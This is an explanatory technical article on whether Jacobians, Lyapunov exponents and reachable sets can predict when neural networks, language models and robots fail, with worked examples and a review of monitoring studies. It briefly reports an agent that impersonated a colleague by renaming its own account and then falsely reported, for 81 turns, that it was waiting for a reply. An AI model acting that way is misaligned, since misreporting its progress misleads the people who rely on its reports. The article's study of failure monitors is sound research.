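# Can measures of an AI system's internal dynamics predict how it will fail at tasks?

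## What are a system's internal dynamics, and what would it mean for them to predict failure?

An AI system computes in steps. At each step, a rule combines the system's internal numbers with any new input to produce the numbers for the next step. The system's internal dynamics are this rule and the paths the numbers follow under it, including whether those paths settle, wander, repeat, or spread apart after a small disturbance. Control engineers study the dynamics of aircraft and vehicles, partly to learn which conditions lead to a crash. More recently, researchers have applied the same tools to neural networks, language models and robots, in the hope that a system's internal numbers change differently when it is about to fail at a task than when it is about to succeed. If they do, measuring those changes could give warning in time to stop or restart the run.

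### State and update map

A system's *state* is the set of numbers inside it that, together with the next input, determine what it does next. The *update map* is the function that computes the new state from the current state and that input.

A recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time and carries a state from each to the next, is the plainest case. The smallest has a state of one number, $h$, and an update map such as

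$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t + x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the task is to report whether the first input was positive or negative, and the sign of $h$ is the answer. Starting from 0, an input of 1 followed by zeros moves the state to 0.76, 0.91, 0.95 and on to about 0.96, where it stays. If a stray input of −1 arrives later, the state drops to 0.72 and climbs back. A stray input of −2.5 throws it to −0.53, from where it slides to −0.96, and the answer is now wrong. Practical recurrent networks have hundreds or thousands of numbers in place of one, but the description carries over unchanged.

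A looped model applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its state before it produces an output. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its opening layers turn the text into an array of numbers $e$. The state $s$ starts as random noise, and the looped block $R$ updates it by computing $s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$ as many times as the user chooses. The closing layers then use the last state to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). With 32 loops, the model's eight layers produce a computation 132 layers deep.

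An ordinary language model can be followed layer by layer as it computes a single token, or token by token as it writes. In the first case, the state is the array of vectors that each layer passes to the next, one vector per token of text, and the update map changes at every step because every layer has its own weights. In the second case, *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) takes the exact state to be the key-value cache, which stores what the attention layers have computed for all the text so far. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) uses the text itself, which is nearly equivalent because the model can rebuild the cache from the text. Both the cache and the text grow with every token, so Karnik and Bansal work with a fixed-size substitute, the vector that one layer produces for the latest token.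 This vector is far easier to handle, but it is not strictly a state, because two texts can give nearly the same vector and still continue differently.

For agents and robots, the state extends beyond the network. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the environment as part of the state, including files, databases and messages already sent. A robot's state includes the position of its arm and of every object the arm might touch. To replay robot runs from the middle, *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) had to restore the simulated world along with the robot's control network. Measurements taken only inside the network therefore miss part of what determines the outcome.

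### The Jacobian and the reachable set

The *Jacobian* is the matrix of partial derivatives of the update map. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the next state changes with one number in the present state, so the matrix describes how a small change in the present state affects the next one. In the one-number network, the Jacobian is a single number that depends on the present state. Near 0, a change of 0.01 grows to 0.02 after one step, while near 0.96 it shrinks to less than 0.002. The singular values of a Jacobian measure this stretching or shrinking over one step, and Lyapunov exponents average it over many steps.

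The *reachable set* contains all the states, or outputs, that a system can reach from a given start within a given number of steps, under an allowed set of inputs or disturbances. Suppose the one-number network starts at 0.96 and any input between −1 and 1 is allowed. After one step the state can lie anywhere from 0.72 to 0.99, so the answer cannot flip, but after three steps the set extends below zero and it can. Bhargava and colleagues define a language model's reachable set as all the outputs that some prompt of limited length can make it write from a given starting text. Karnik and Bansal instead fix a region of harmful outputs and look for all the states from which the model will enter it, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube.

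Researchers call measures like these mechanistic. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word in research on neural networks. The broad technical use covers any description of a model's weights or internal activity, including a Jacobian. The narrow use requires a causal mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly distinguishes identifying the causal process that produces a phenomenon from describing a statistical correlation. A Jacobian meets the narrow standard for a single step, because it describes how the next state would change if someone changed the current one slightly. But finding that runs with large Jacobians fail more often would establish only a correlation. To show that the Jacobian affects failure, researchers would need to change it, leave everything else the same, and see the failures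 change too.

The measures are also local. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes around one state over one step. When the one-number network's state is 0.96, small changes shrink, but an input of −2.5 still flips its answer. A reachable set accounts for large inputs, but only from the chosen start and for the chosen number of steps.

Two rival signals, output confidence and probes, are much easier to get. Output confidence uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its own output, or the agreement among several outputs it samples. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from the model's internal states. *SAFE* (2025) compared both on robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its confidence scores included the improbability of the least likely token in an action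 and the spread among ten sampled actions. Its probe was a network of one or two layers that produced a running risk score, trained on final-layer vectors from runs labelled as successes and failures. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses probes of this kind to stop language-model agents early.

Probes and Jacobians are easy to confuse because both concern a system's internal numbers. A probe must be trained on labelled failures, and it will learn whatever separates the labels, including the identity of the task, whereas one can compute a Jacobian for a system that has never failed. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Karnik and Bansal define their measure as a reachable set, but they estimate it with a network trained on the outputs of an offensive-language classifier, which makes the measure a probe.

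### Failures and failure modes

Wang and colleagues borrow three terms from dependable computing. A fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the state, and a failure is a violation of what the task required. A *failure mode* is a recognisable kind of failure. For example, a language model might give the wrong year for a treaty, carry on halfway through a derivation with a quantity it has already eliminated, or print the same sentence until it hits the length limit. A robot arm might stop over the table and never move again. A benchmark would score all four as zero, but there is little reason to expect one measure of dynamics to detect them all. Repetition suggests that the internal state keeps returning to where it was, while freezing suggests that the state has stopped changing. The wrong year may leave no trace in the dynamics. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin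 and colleagues, 2026) points out that a looped model can settle into a stable state and still give a wrong answer.

Robot studies show this unevenness. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors. One does well when the robot makes fast, jerky motions in unfamiliar situations, and the other tends to catch more failures when the robot endlessly retries the same action. Only the combination is reliable across tasks. Many failures are not movement errors. In *Body and Soul* (2026), the robot went for the wrong object in 24% of failures and lost track of the task's order or progress in 19%.

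A failure mode also describes symptoms, which can appear long after the cause. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a software repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The label "endless repetition" describes those 81 turns but not the mistake that led to them. Wang and colleagues also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. The fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. Only 38 of the annotations were high-confidence, so the exact figures are uncertain. If they are roughly right, a measure that responds to the repetition itself would detect the failure long after the fault occurred.

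### Which model, which task, which attempt

"This measure predicts failure" can mean three things. It can mean that, among several trained models, those with a certain kind of dynamics fail more. It can mean that a given model fails more on tasks that produce a certain kind of dynamics. Or it can mean that when one model tries one task ten times and fails four times, the measure identifies the four failed attempts.

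Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, draw the same distinctions for coding agents, which fix reported problems ("issues") in software. They suggest replacing a weak model with a stronger one, giving up on a hard issue or passing it to a person, and retrying only after a bad run, where the model fails on an issue it can solve. Bad runs are common enough to matter. In repeated runs of two older Llama models on 522 issues, the difficulty of the issue accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences from run to run accounted for 42%. *Body and Soul* similarly separates a robot's failures on tasks it has completed in another trial from failures on tasks it has never completed.

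Claims about which model will fail, which problems it will get wrong, and which attempts will fail each need different evidence. Viakhirev and colleagues measured whether the state settles or drifts in every network they trained, then compared the networks. Their comparison is evidence about which trained network will fail, but not about which puzzles a given network will get wrong. A claim about attempts needs repeated attempts at the same task with mixed results. Something has to make those attempts differ, such as randomly sampled tokens, the random starting state of a model like Huginn, or noise in a robot's camera. A language model that always picks the most likely token gives the same output each time it gets the same prompt, so there is only one attempt to predict.

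The usual score for any of the three is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. If a system fails two attempts, with risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and succeeds at three, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one failure and one success. The failure has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair, so a measure that gives every attempt the same score gets 0.5, the value for guessing. A perfect ranking gets 1.

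AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it gives no guidance on where to set an alarm. It also depends on which end of the scale counts as risky. Reversing the direction for the five scores changes 0.83 to 0.17. This matters for a Jacobian because strong stretching and strong shrinking could each plausibly go with failure, and if a researcher picks the direction after seeing the results, a good part of the score may come from that choice. AUROC also depends on which attempts are paired. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), a predictor that used only how often each coding task gets solved reached 0.97 when attempts at all tasks were pooled, but 0.50 between attempts at the same task.

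### When a prediction is worth having

Even a measure that scores well above 0.5 is useful only if it provides information that easier-to-obtain signals lack, arrives early enough to act on, and leads to a better decision.

Simple signals can predict failure surprisingly well. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a published monitor for robot failures with a baseline that only counted steps. On a task called PushT, the step counter reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone) of 0.971, against 0.712 for the monitor. A successful run ends when the robot succeeds, while every failed test run continued to the limit of 38 steps, so an alarm that goes off late enough flags all the failures and few of the successes. Elapsed time is legitimate to use during a run and takes almost no computation, so a measure that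 requires access to a network's internals and many derivatives has to predict failure better than elapsed time does.

The clock's success also shows why timing needs its own test, because an alarm near the step limit comes too late to prevent the failure. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which is to predict failure before the robot reaches a state from which, by the study's estimate, it can no longer recover. Karnik and Bansal measure the lead time in tokens and report that the better of their monitors predicts harmful text 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. That is enough to stop the output before the harmful text appears, but hardly enough for a person to step in.

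An early and fairly accurate alarm can still make matters worse, since every false alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that robot monitors passed the usual tests of detection and timing in 61 of 75 verdicts. But when the comparison also counted restarts against the monitors, they did better than a policy of never intervening in none of 15 verdicts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how good a monitor for language-model agents must be before stopping unpromising runs helps under a fixed token budget. The monitor would need an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 when comparing attempts at the same task, and the early monitors examined in the paper had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

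## What does a Jacobian say about a system, and how is it computed?

For a language model with 4,096 numbers per token, the Jacobian of a single layer has 16.8 million entries. To compare layers, models or attempts, researchers reduce these entries to a few summary numbers. The choice of summary matters because two summaries of the same matrix can both be correct even when one indicates that disturbances die out and the other indicates that they quadruple.

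### How a small change travels

Let $F$ be the update map, $h$ the present state and $d$ a small change to it. To first order,

$$F(h+d) \approx F(h) + Jd,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian at $h$. The error shrinks with the square of $d$, so halving the change roughly quarters the error. After one step the disturbed and undisturbed runs therefore differ by about $Jd$. The next step starts from a new state, which has its own Jacobian, and the difference becomes $J_2J_1d$. After $T$ steps it is

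$$d_T \approx J_T J_{T-1}\cdots J_1\, d.$$

When the one-number network starts at 0 and receives an input of 1 followed by zeros, its first three Jacobians are 0.84, 0.35 and 0.20. Their product is about 0.06, so a change of 0.01 in the starting state leaves a difference of about 0.0006 three steps later. Multiplying by the Jacobian is inaccurate for large changes. At 0 with no input, the Jacobian is 2, so a change of 1 should become 2, but tanh limits it to 0.96.

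When the state has more than one number, the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Suppose that the Jacobian at every step is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each number passes half of its change on to itself, and the second also passes four times its change to the first. A change of (1, 0) halves at every step. A change of (0, 1) becomes (4, 0.5), then (4, 0.25), (3, 0.125), (2, 0.06) and (1.25, 0.03). It roughly quadruples in the first step and takes six steps to fall below its original size, because the second number keeps adding to the first as it fades.

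### Growth in one step and in the long run

The *largest singular value* of a Jacobian is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a small change in one step, so it is the right summary of the worst-case effect of a small change over a single step. For the example matrix it is 4.06, slightly more than 4 because the most stretched direction, roughly (0.12, 0.99), includes a small change in the first number. The smallest singular value, here 0.06, is the factor for the direction that the matrix stretches least.

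The *spectral radius* is the largest absolute value of a matrix's eigenvalues. When the same matrix is applied repeatedly, small changes eventually shrink to zero exactly when the spectral radius is below 1. Near a fixed point (a state that the update map leaves unchanged), nearly the same matrix applies at every step. Both eigenvalues of the example matrix are 0.5, so small changes eventually shrink to zero under repeated application, but a monitor that tracked only the spectral radius would miss the temporary fourfold growth.

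For a *normal* matrix, whose eigenvectors are orthogonal, the two summaries agree, because the singular values equal the absolute eigenvalues. The example is strongly *non-normal*: all its eigenvectors lie along the single direction (1, 0). One common measure of non-normality, the Henrici departure, compares the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ with the overall size of the matrix:

$$\delta(J) = \frac{\sqrt{\|J\|^2 - \sum_i |\lambda_i|^2}}{\|J\|}, \qquad \|J\|^2 = \text{the sum of the squared entries}.$$

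The departure from normality ranges from 0 for a normal matrix to 1. In the example, the squared entries add up to 16.5 and the squared eigenvalues to 0.5, so the departure is 0.98. When the departure is high, changes may grow for a while even if the eigenvalues indicate decay.

Eigenvalues are also of little use when the Jacobian changes from step to step. The example matrix and its transpose each have a spectral radius of 0.5, but applying one after the other gives a product with a spectral radius of 16.5. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) bases its theory of why language models miss their own errors partly on a false lemma, which states that the spectral radius of a product never exceeds the product of the spectral radii. For these two matrices, that limit would be 0.25.

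*Lyapunov exponents* handle changing Jacobians by working with the whole product. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, define them for a transformer by treating its layers as time steps. If $s_i(T)$ is the $i$-th singular value of the product over $T$ steps, the finite-time exponent is

$$\chi_i(T) = \frac{1}{T}\log s_i(T).$$

The largest exponent gives the average growth rate per step of the most amplified change. In the classical definition $T$ goes to infinity, which is impossible in a network with a few dozen layers, so the result depends on the window. The powers of the example matrix show how much:

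| Steps | Off-diagonal entry | Largest singular value of the product | Largest finite-time exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.06 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.02 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.01 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.25 |

The exponent approaches the logarithm of 0.5, about −0.69, but after 100 steps it has only reached −0.63. Viakhirev and colleagues label a looped network as drifting if its largest exponent is above 0.05 and as settling if it is below −0.05. By those thresholds, the example would count as drifting if measured over four steps, marginal over five or six, and settling over seven. Exponents from different models or attempts are therefore comparable only when measured over the same number of steps, and an exponent measured over only a few steps may reflect little except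 the initial burst.

### Computing the numbers without the full matrix

Neural-network libraries can multiply a Jacobian by a vector without building the full matrix. Forward-mode automatic differentiation carries a direction $v$ through the computation alongside the state and returns $Jv$, the *Jacobian-vector product*. Reverse mode, the backpropagation used in training, starts from a vector $u$ on the output side and returns $J^\top u$. Each takes a small multiple of the compute needed to run the step itself. Forward mode is less common, but *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) points out that one can construct it from reverse mode. A cruder way to approximate $Jv$ is to run the step from $h + \epsilon v$ and from $h - \epsilon v$ and divide the difference between the results by $2\epsilon$. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) does this for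 changes to a network's weights.

*Power iteration* finds the largest singular value from these products. It starts with a random direction $v$ of length 1 and repeats three operations:

1. Compute $u = Jv$. The length of $u$ is the current estimate.
2. Compute $w = J^\top u$.
3. Divide $w$ by its length and use the result as the new $v$.

Each round increases the share of $v$ that lies along the most stretched direction. On the example matrix, the unlucky start (1, 0) gives an estimate of 0.5, but one round later the estimate is 4.06. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) explains that the speed of convergence depends on the square of the ratio between the second-largest and the largest singular value, and that stopping early gives an underestimate. If the two values are nearly equal, the direction takes many rounds to settle.

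Trying some random directions instead of running the iteration shows typical growth, not the worst case. In networks that Viakhirev and colleagues trained with their full recipe, changes in random directions did not grow, although the largest singular value was about 5. The state has 256 numbers, so a random direction typically has only about a sixteenth of its length along any one chosen direction, and therefore little along the few that grow.

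Lyapunov exponents over long runs can't be computed by simply multiplying all the Jacobians together and taking singular values at the end, because the product quickly becomes ill-conditioned, as *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) notes. If two directions differ in growth rate by 0.5 per step, their sizes differ after 100 steps by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. Double-precision numbers carry only about 16 digits, so the slower direction is lost to rounding error.

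The standard remedy, which Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published in 1980, straightens the directions out as it goes. In the form that *Gradient Flossing* (2023) gives for recurrent networks, it works like this:

1. Run the system for a while without recording, so that the state and the directions lose the influence of their starting values.
2. Keep $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1 as the columns of a matrix $Q$.
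3. Multiply every column by the Jacobian at the current state.
4. Factor the result as $Q'R$, where $Q'$ again has perpendicular columns of length 1 and $R$ is upper triangular. The diagonal of $R$ records how much each direction stretched, after subtracting the parts that lie along earlier directions.
5. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry's absolute value to a running total, move to the next state, and continue from operation 3 with $Q'$ in place of $Q$.
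6. At the end, divide each total by the number of recorded steps.

The factoring is not needed after every step, as long as the columns stay clearly distinct. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) suggests a short, rough first run to find out how often it is needed. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) used 100 steps on each of 10 input sequences and averaged the results.

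A transformer has too few layers for a warm-up, so the starting directions matter. On the example matrix, a QR run that starts with (1, 0) and (0, 1), in that order, gives −0.69 for both exponents from the first step on and misses the amplification entirely. With the order reversed, the first exponent starts at 1.39. Applying power iteration to the whole product of Jacobians is safer for short windows. This needs no extra tools, because automatic differentiation can run through all the layers at once.

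The cost depends mostly on how many directions one wants. For a state of 4,096 numbers:

- **The full Jacobian** takes 4,096 reverse passes, one per row, and fills 67 megabytes in single precision. Its exact singular values then take a number of operations on the order of 4,096³, or about 7 × 10¹⁰.
- **The largest singular value** takes 40 passes with 20 rounds of power iteration, about 1% of the passes for the full matrix.
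- **The top eight Lyapunov exponents** take eight Jacobian-vector products per step, plus about half a million operations for the factoring, which is negligible beside the products.
- **All 4,096 exponents** take 4,096 products per step and a factoring that again grows with the cube of the dimension. *Chaotic Dynamics and Fractal Geometry in Ring Lattice Systems* (2024) describes this as a substantial burden with only 60 dimensions, partly because the factoring is hard to spread over many processors.

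These figures treat one token's vector as the state. The vectors for 1,000 tokens together contain 4.1 million numbers, and their full Jacobian would fill 67 terabytes. At that size, only the methods that follow a few directions remain practical.

### The Jacobians of trained language models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the full Jacobian matrices of the residual stream across every layer of three models. The residual stream is the vector that each layer of a transformer receives for a token, adds to, and passes on. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which each have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, and Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers and 2,560 numbers per token. For each model, Fernando and Guitchounts used 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. They also measured OLMo at two earlier stages, including step 0, when its weights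 were still random. This comparison separates the effects of training from those of the architecture, which are already present at step 0.

In Llama, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value is around a million in the first five layers, falls to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle, and rises to between 100,000 and a million near the end. Most of this pattern comes from changes in the smallest singular value, not from strong amplification. The early and late layers nearly erase some directions, while the largest singular value stays comparatively steady from the middle layers on.

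Non-normality changes more smoothly with depth. Llama's Henrici departure falls from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones. Fernando and Guitchounts also take the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and measure their overlap with the 64 output directions that they turn into. This *self-alignment* is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. (With one direction in place of 64, the two-by-two example scores 0.06.) The averages by depth were:

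| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, trained | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The near-symmetry of the late layers comes largely from the architecture. Each layer adds its output to its input, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a learned part, $J = I + R$. When $R$ is small, $J$ is nearly symmetric and its singular values lie near 1, whatever the layer computes. Fernando and Guitchounts tested this by subtracting the identity. In Llama, the self-alignment of $R$ alone stays below about 0.20 at every depth, while its share of $J$ changes with depth. The non-normality of the early and middle layers, by contrast, grows during training.

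A bottleneck across the whole network also develops during training. The paper measures this by multiplying the layers' Jacobians together and calculating the product's effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for its total size. Llama's last layer alone has an effective rank of 436, but all 32 layers together have one of 6.7. A small change to the first layer's input can therefore affect the final state in only about seven independent ways. Gemma's figure is 5.9. OLMo's falls from 326 before training to about 42 after it, a factor of about eight rather than the "two orders of magnitude" stated in the paper's text. The true fall may be larger, because the calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values, which capped the untrained figure at 512.

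They then tested whether non-normality produces the bottleneck. A Schur decomposition splits a matrix into its eigenvalues and a strictly triangular remainder. The two-by-two example is already in this form, with the 4 as the remainder. Deleting the 4 leaves both eigenvalues at 0.5 but raises the effective rank from 1.00 to 2. Deleting the remainder from every layer of Llama raised the effective rank of the product from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the effective rank to 2.5. The effect was similar in trained OLMo and Gemma, but almost absent in untrained OLMo. This is good evidence about the matrices, but it leaves open whether any of this structure is related to failure. The operation changed a linear approximation, not the running model, and the study included no measure of whether the models answered anything correctly.

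Some of the study's other claims deserve less weight. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the models route information through rotations because about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each of which rotates a plane while stretching or shrinking it. But a real matrix of this size with random Gaussian entries has only about 51 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too. They also call the early layers rotators because of their low self-alignment, although a pure rotation is a normal matrix. Finally, they fed each layer only the last token's vector, which left attention no other tokens to use, so these Jacobians omit how a change at one token affects others.

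### What distorts the numbers

Singular values depend on the units of the state. If we record the second number of the example in units one-eighth the size, its values become eight times as large. The 4 in the matrix becomes 0.5, and the largest singular value drops from 4.06 to 0.81. The system behaves as before, and its spectral radius is still 0.5, but the largest singular value no longer shows the amplification. This is a practical problem in transformers, where a few entries of the hidden state are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, as Ostrow and colleagues note. Before comparing two models, a researcher has to put their states on a common scale, for instance by dividing each coordinate by its usual spread.

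Normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard length, have a similar effect. Dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). A small change to the input along the vector's direction doesn't affect the output, and a small change at right angles to it shrinks fivefold. Starting from (6, 8) gives the same output, but the shrinking is tenfold. Singular values measured across such a layer therefore partly reflect the length of the input vector. Viakhirev and colleagues measured exponents of almost exactly zero in the looped model Huginn, and they concede that normalisation would partly produce this whatever the model computes.

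Averaging Jacobians over many texts introduces another distortion. The example matrix and its transpose both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, but their average has eigenvalues of 2.5 and −1.5. Fernando and Guitchounts computed eigenvalues from Jacobians averaged over all 1,000 passages. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 individual Jacobians for each of four language models, with up to 5,120 numbers per token, and found that the singular values of the average can differ greatly from those of the individual matrices. Averages are still useful for other purposes. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) averages Jacobians over 1,000 prompts to identify which words a state inclines the model to produce. But an average can't distinguish a failing attempt from a successful one, since it is the same for both.

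Token sampling limits what a Jacobian can capture when a language model writes. One token's state influences the next by two routes. The first is attention, which reads stored information about earlier tokens and is smooth. The second is the token that the model picks. The token probabilities vary smoothly with the state, but for a given random draw, a small change in the state either leaves the token the same, so the derivative is zero, or changes the token, so the next state jumps. Petrova and Vejsiu multiply Jacobians from token to token as if the whole process were smooth. Ostrow and colleagues keep the text fixed, which is valid but covers only the attention route. When a failure begins with one wrong word, the route through the picked token may be the one that matters. The gap between the two highest token probabilities, a simple measure of output confidence, may then be a better guide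 to how close the model came to picking a different word.

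## How is the size of a reachable set defined and estimated?

Unlike a Jacobian, a reachable set covers large changes as well as small ones, so its size depends on which changes the researcher allows. The reported size also depends on how the researcher defines "size" and estimates the set, which usually can't be computed exactly.

### The forward reachable set

Let $F(h,x)$ be the update map for state $h$ and input $x$, $S$ a set of starting states and $U$ a set of allowed inputs. The forward reachable set grows step by step:

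$$\mathcal R_0 = S, \qquad \mathcal R_{t+1} = \{F(h,x) : h \in \mathcal R_t,\ x \in U\}.$$

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) defines the reachable sets of recurrent layers this way. A researcher has to choose the start $S$, the inputs $U$, the number of steps, and whether to count states or outputs. The set of outputs can stay the same while the set of states changes a great deal. For example, in the one-number network from the first section, the answer is the sign of the state, so the reachable states can spread from a point to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9 without adding a second answer.

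The result can depend entirely on which inputs are allowed. As the first section showed, inputs between −1 and 1 can flip the network's answer within three steps from the settled state near 0.96. With inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the state can never fall below 0.80, so the answer can never flip. The threshold is about 0.53, so raising the input limit from 0.50 to 0.55 would change a researcher's conclusion about whether this state can ever fail.

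### The backward reachable tube

One can also work backwards from failure. In control engineering, a system usually has a controller that tries to prevent failure, and disturbances that may cause it. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the backward reachable tube as all the states from which, whatever the controller does, some disturbance brings the system into the failure region within a given time. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this from the backward reachable set, which contains the states that lead to the system being in the region at exactly the end of that time. The tube is usually better for safety, because a robot that hits a wall halfway through a run has failed even if it ends up somewhere harmless.

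The one-number network has no controller, so its tube contains every state from which some allowed inputs lead to failure, defined here as a negative state. With inputs between −1 and 1, the one-step tube contains all states below 0.5, the two-step tube all states below 0.77, and the three-step tube every state the network can have. With inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the tube does not extend past 0.585 for any number of steps.

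A large tube is undesirable only if the target is a failure. In *Reachability as a Unifying Framework for Computing Helicopter Safe Operating Conditions* (2020), the tube contains the states from which some choice of controls brings the helicopter to safety, so a larger tube is better.

### Ellipsoids and the meaning of size

In a linear system, where each step multiplies the state by a matrix $A$, the shape of the reachable set is known exactly. After $T$ steps, a ball of starting states with radius $r$ becomes an ellipsoid whose half-axes are $r$ times the singular values of the matrix power $A^T$. For a nonlinear network, the product of the Jacobians replaces $A^T$, as long as $r$ is small.

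In one step, the matrix from the previous section, with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5), turns a disc of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes of 4.06 and 0.06. The ellipse has a quarter of the disc's area, but its longest half-axis is about four times the disc's radius. Which measure of size matters depends on how the system uses the state. If the system's answer depends only on the state's first number, the relevant extent of the ellipse is 4.03, compared with 0.5 if it depends only on the second.

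Volume becomes still less informative when the state has many numbers, because it is proportional to the product of all the half-axes. In 4,096 dimensions, shortening every half-axis by 1% divides the volume by nearly $10^{18}$, although the states barely move.

Disturbances may also arrive at every step. Let $h_{t+1} = Ah_t + Bw_t$, where $B$ determines which parts of the state the disturbance $w_t$ can touch, and let the squared lengths of all the disturbances add up to at most 1. Starting from zero, the reachable set is then an ellipsoid whose half-axes are the square roots of the eigenvalues of

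$$W_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} A^k B B^\top (A^\top)^k.$$

This matrix is the *controllability Gramian*. Each term carries a disturbance through $k$ further steps, so the Gramian includes temporary growth. For the example matrix and an unlimited number of steps, it gives:

| Where disturbances enter | Half-axes | Area | Trace of the Gramian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers | 7.00 and 1.03 | 22.7 | 50.1 |
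| First number only | 1.15 and 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Second number only | 6.91 and 1.03 | 22.3 | 48.7 |

The system is the same in every row. Disturbances to the second number reach almost as far as disturbances to both, because the second number feeds the first, while disturbances to the first number affect only that number. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) lists several ways to reduce a Gramian to one number. The trace reflects the average over all directions, the determinant reflects volume, the smallest eigenvalue describes the hardest direction to reach, and the rank is the number of reachable directions. Anyone who claims that reachable sets are larger before failures therefore has to say which measure they used.

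### Bounds that are guaranteed to contain the set

Large nonlinear networks have no such formula, but we can compute a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the true one. *Interval bound propagation* does this by tracking a lower and an upper limit for each input and activation. If the limits entering a linear layer $A$ are $c - r$ and $c + r$, the outputs have centre $Ac$ and half-widths $|A|r$, where $|A|$ is $A$ with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The whole method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

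Interval arithmetic does not track how the numbers depend on one another. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, give the example of adding $1 + x + 2y$ to $1 - x - 2y + z$, with every variable between −1 and 1. The sum is $2 + z$, which lies between 1 and 3. Interval arithmetic treats the two expressions as unrelated and gives a range from −5 to 9.

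Such losses compound with depth. Xie and Alanwar's simplest example is a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), which turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15% at every step. A turned square needs a larger upright square around it, so the bounding box grows by 20% per step. With disturbances of size $\epsilon$ at each step, no state gets further than $4.7\epsilon$ from zero, but after 50 steps the half-width of the box is about $22{,}700\epsilon$. Krukowski and colleagues show that in $n$ dimensions, a random rotation widens the box by a factor of about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ per layer. With 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers, the total factor is roughly $10^{54}$. A transformer's layers are not random rotations, but they mix positive and negative weights, which is enough to cause the same kind of loss.

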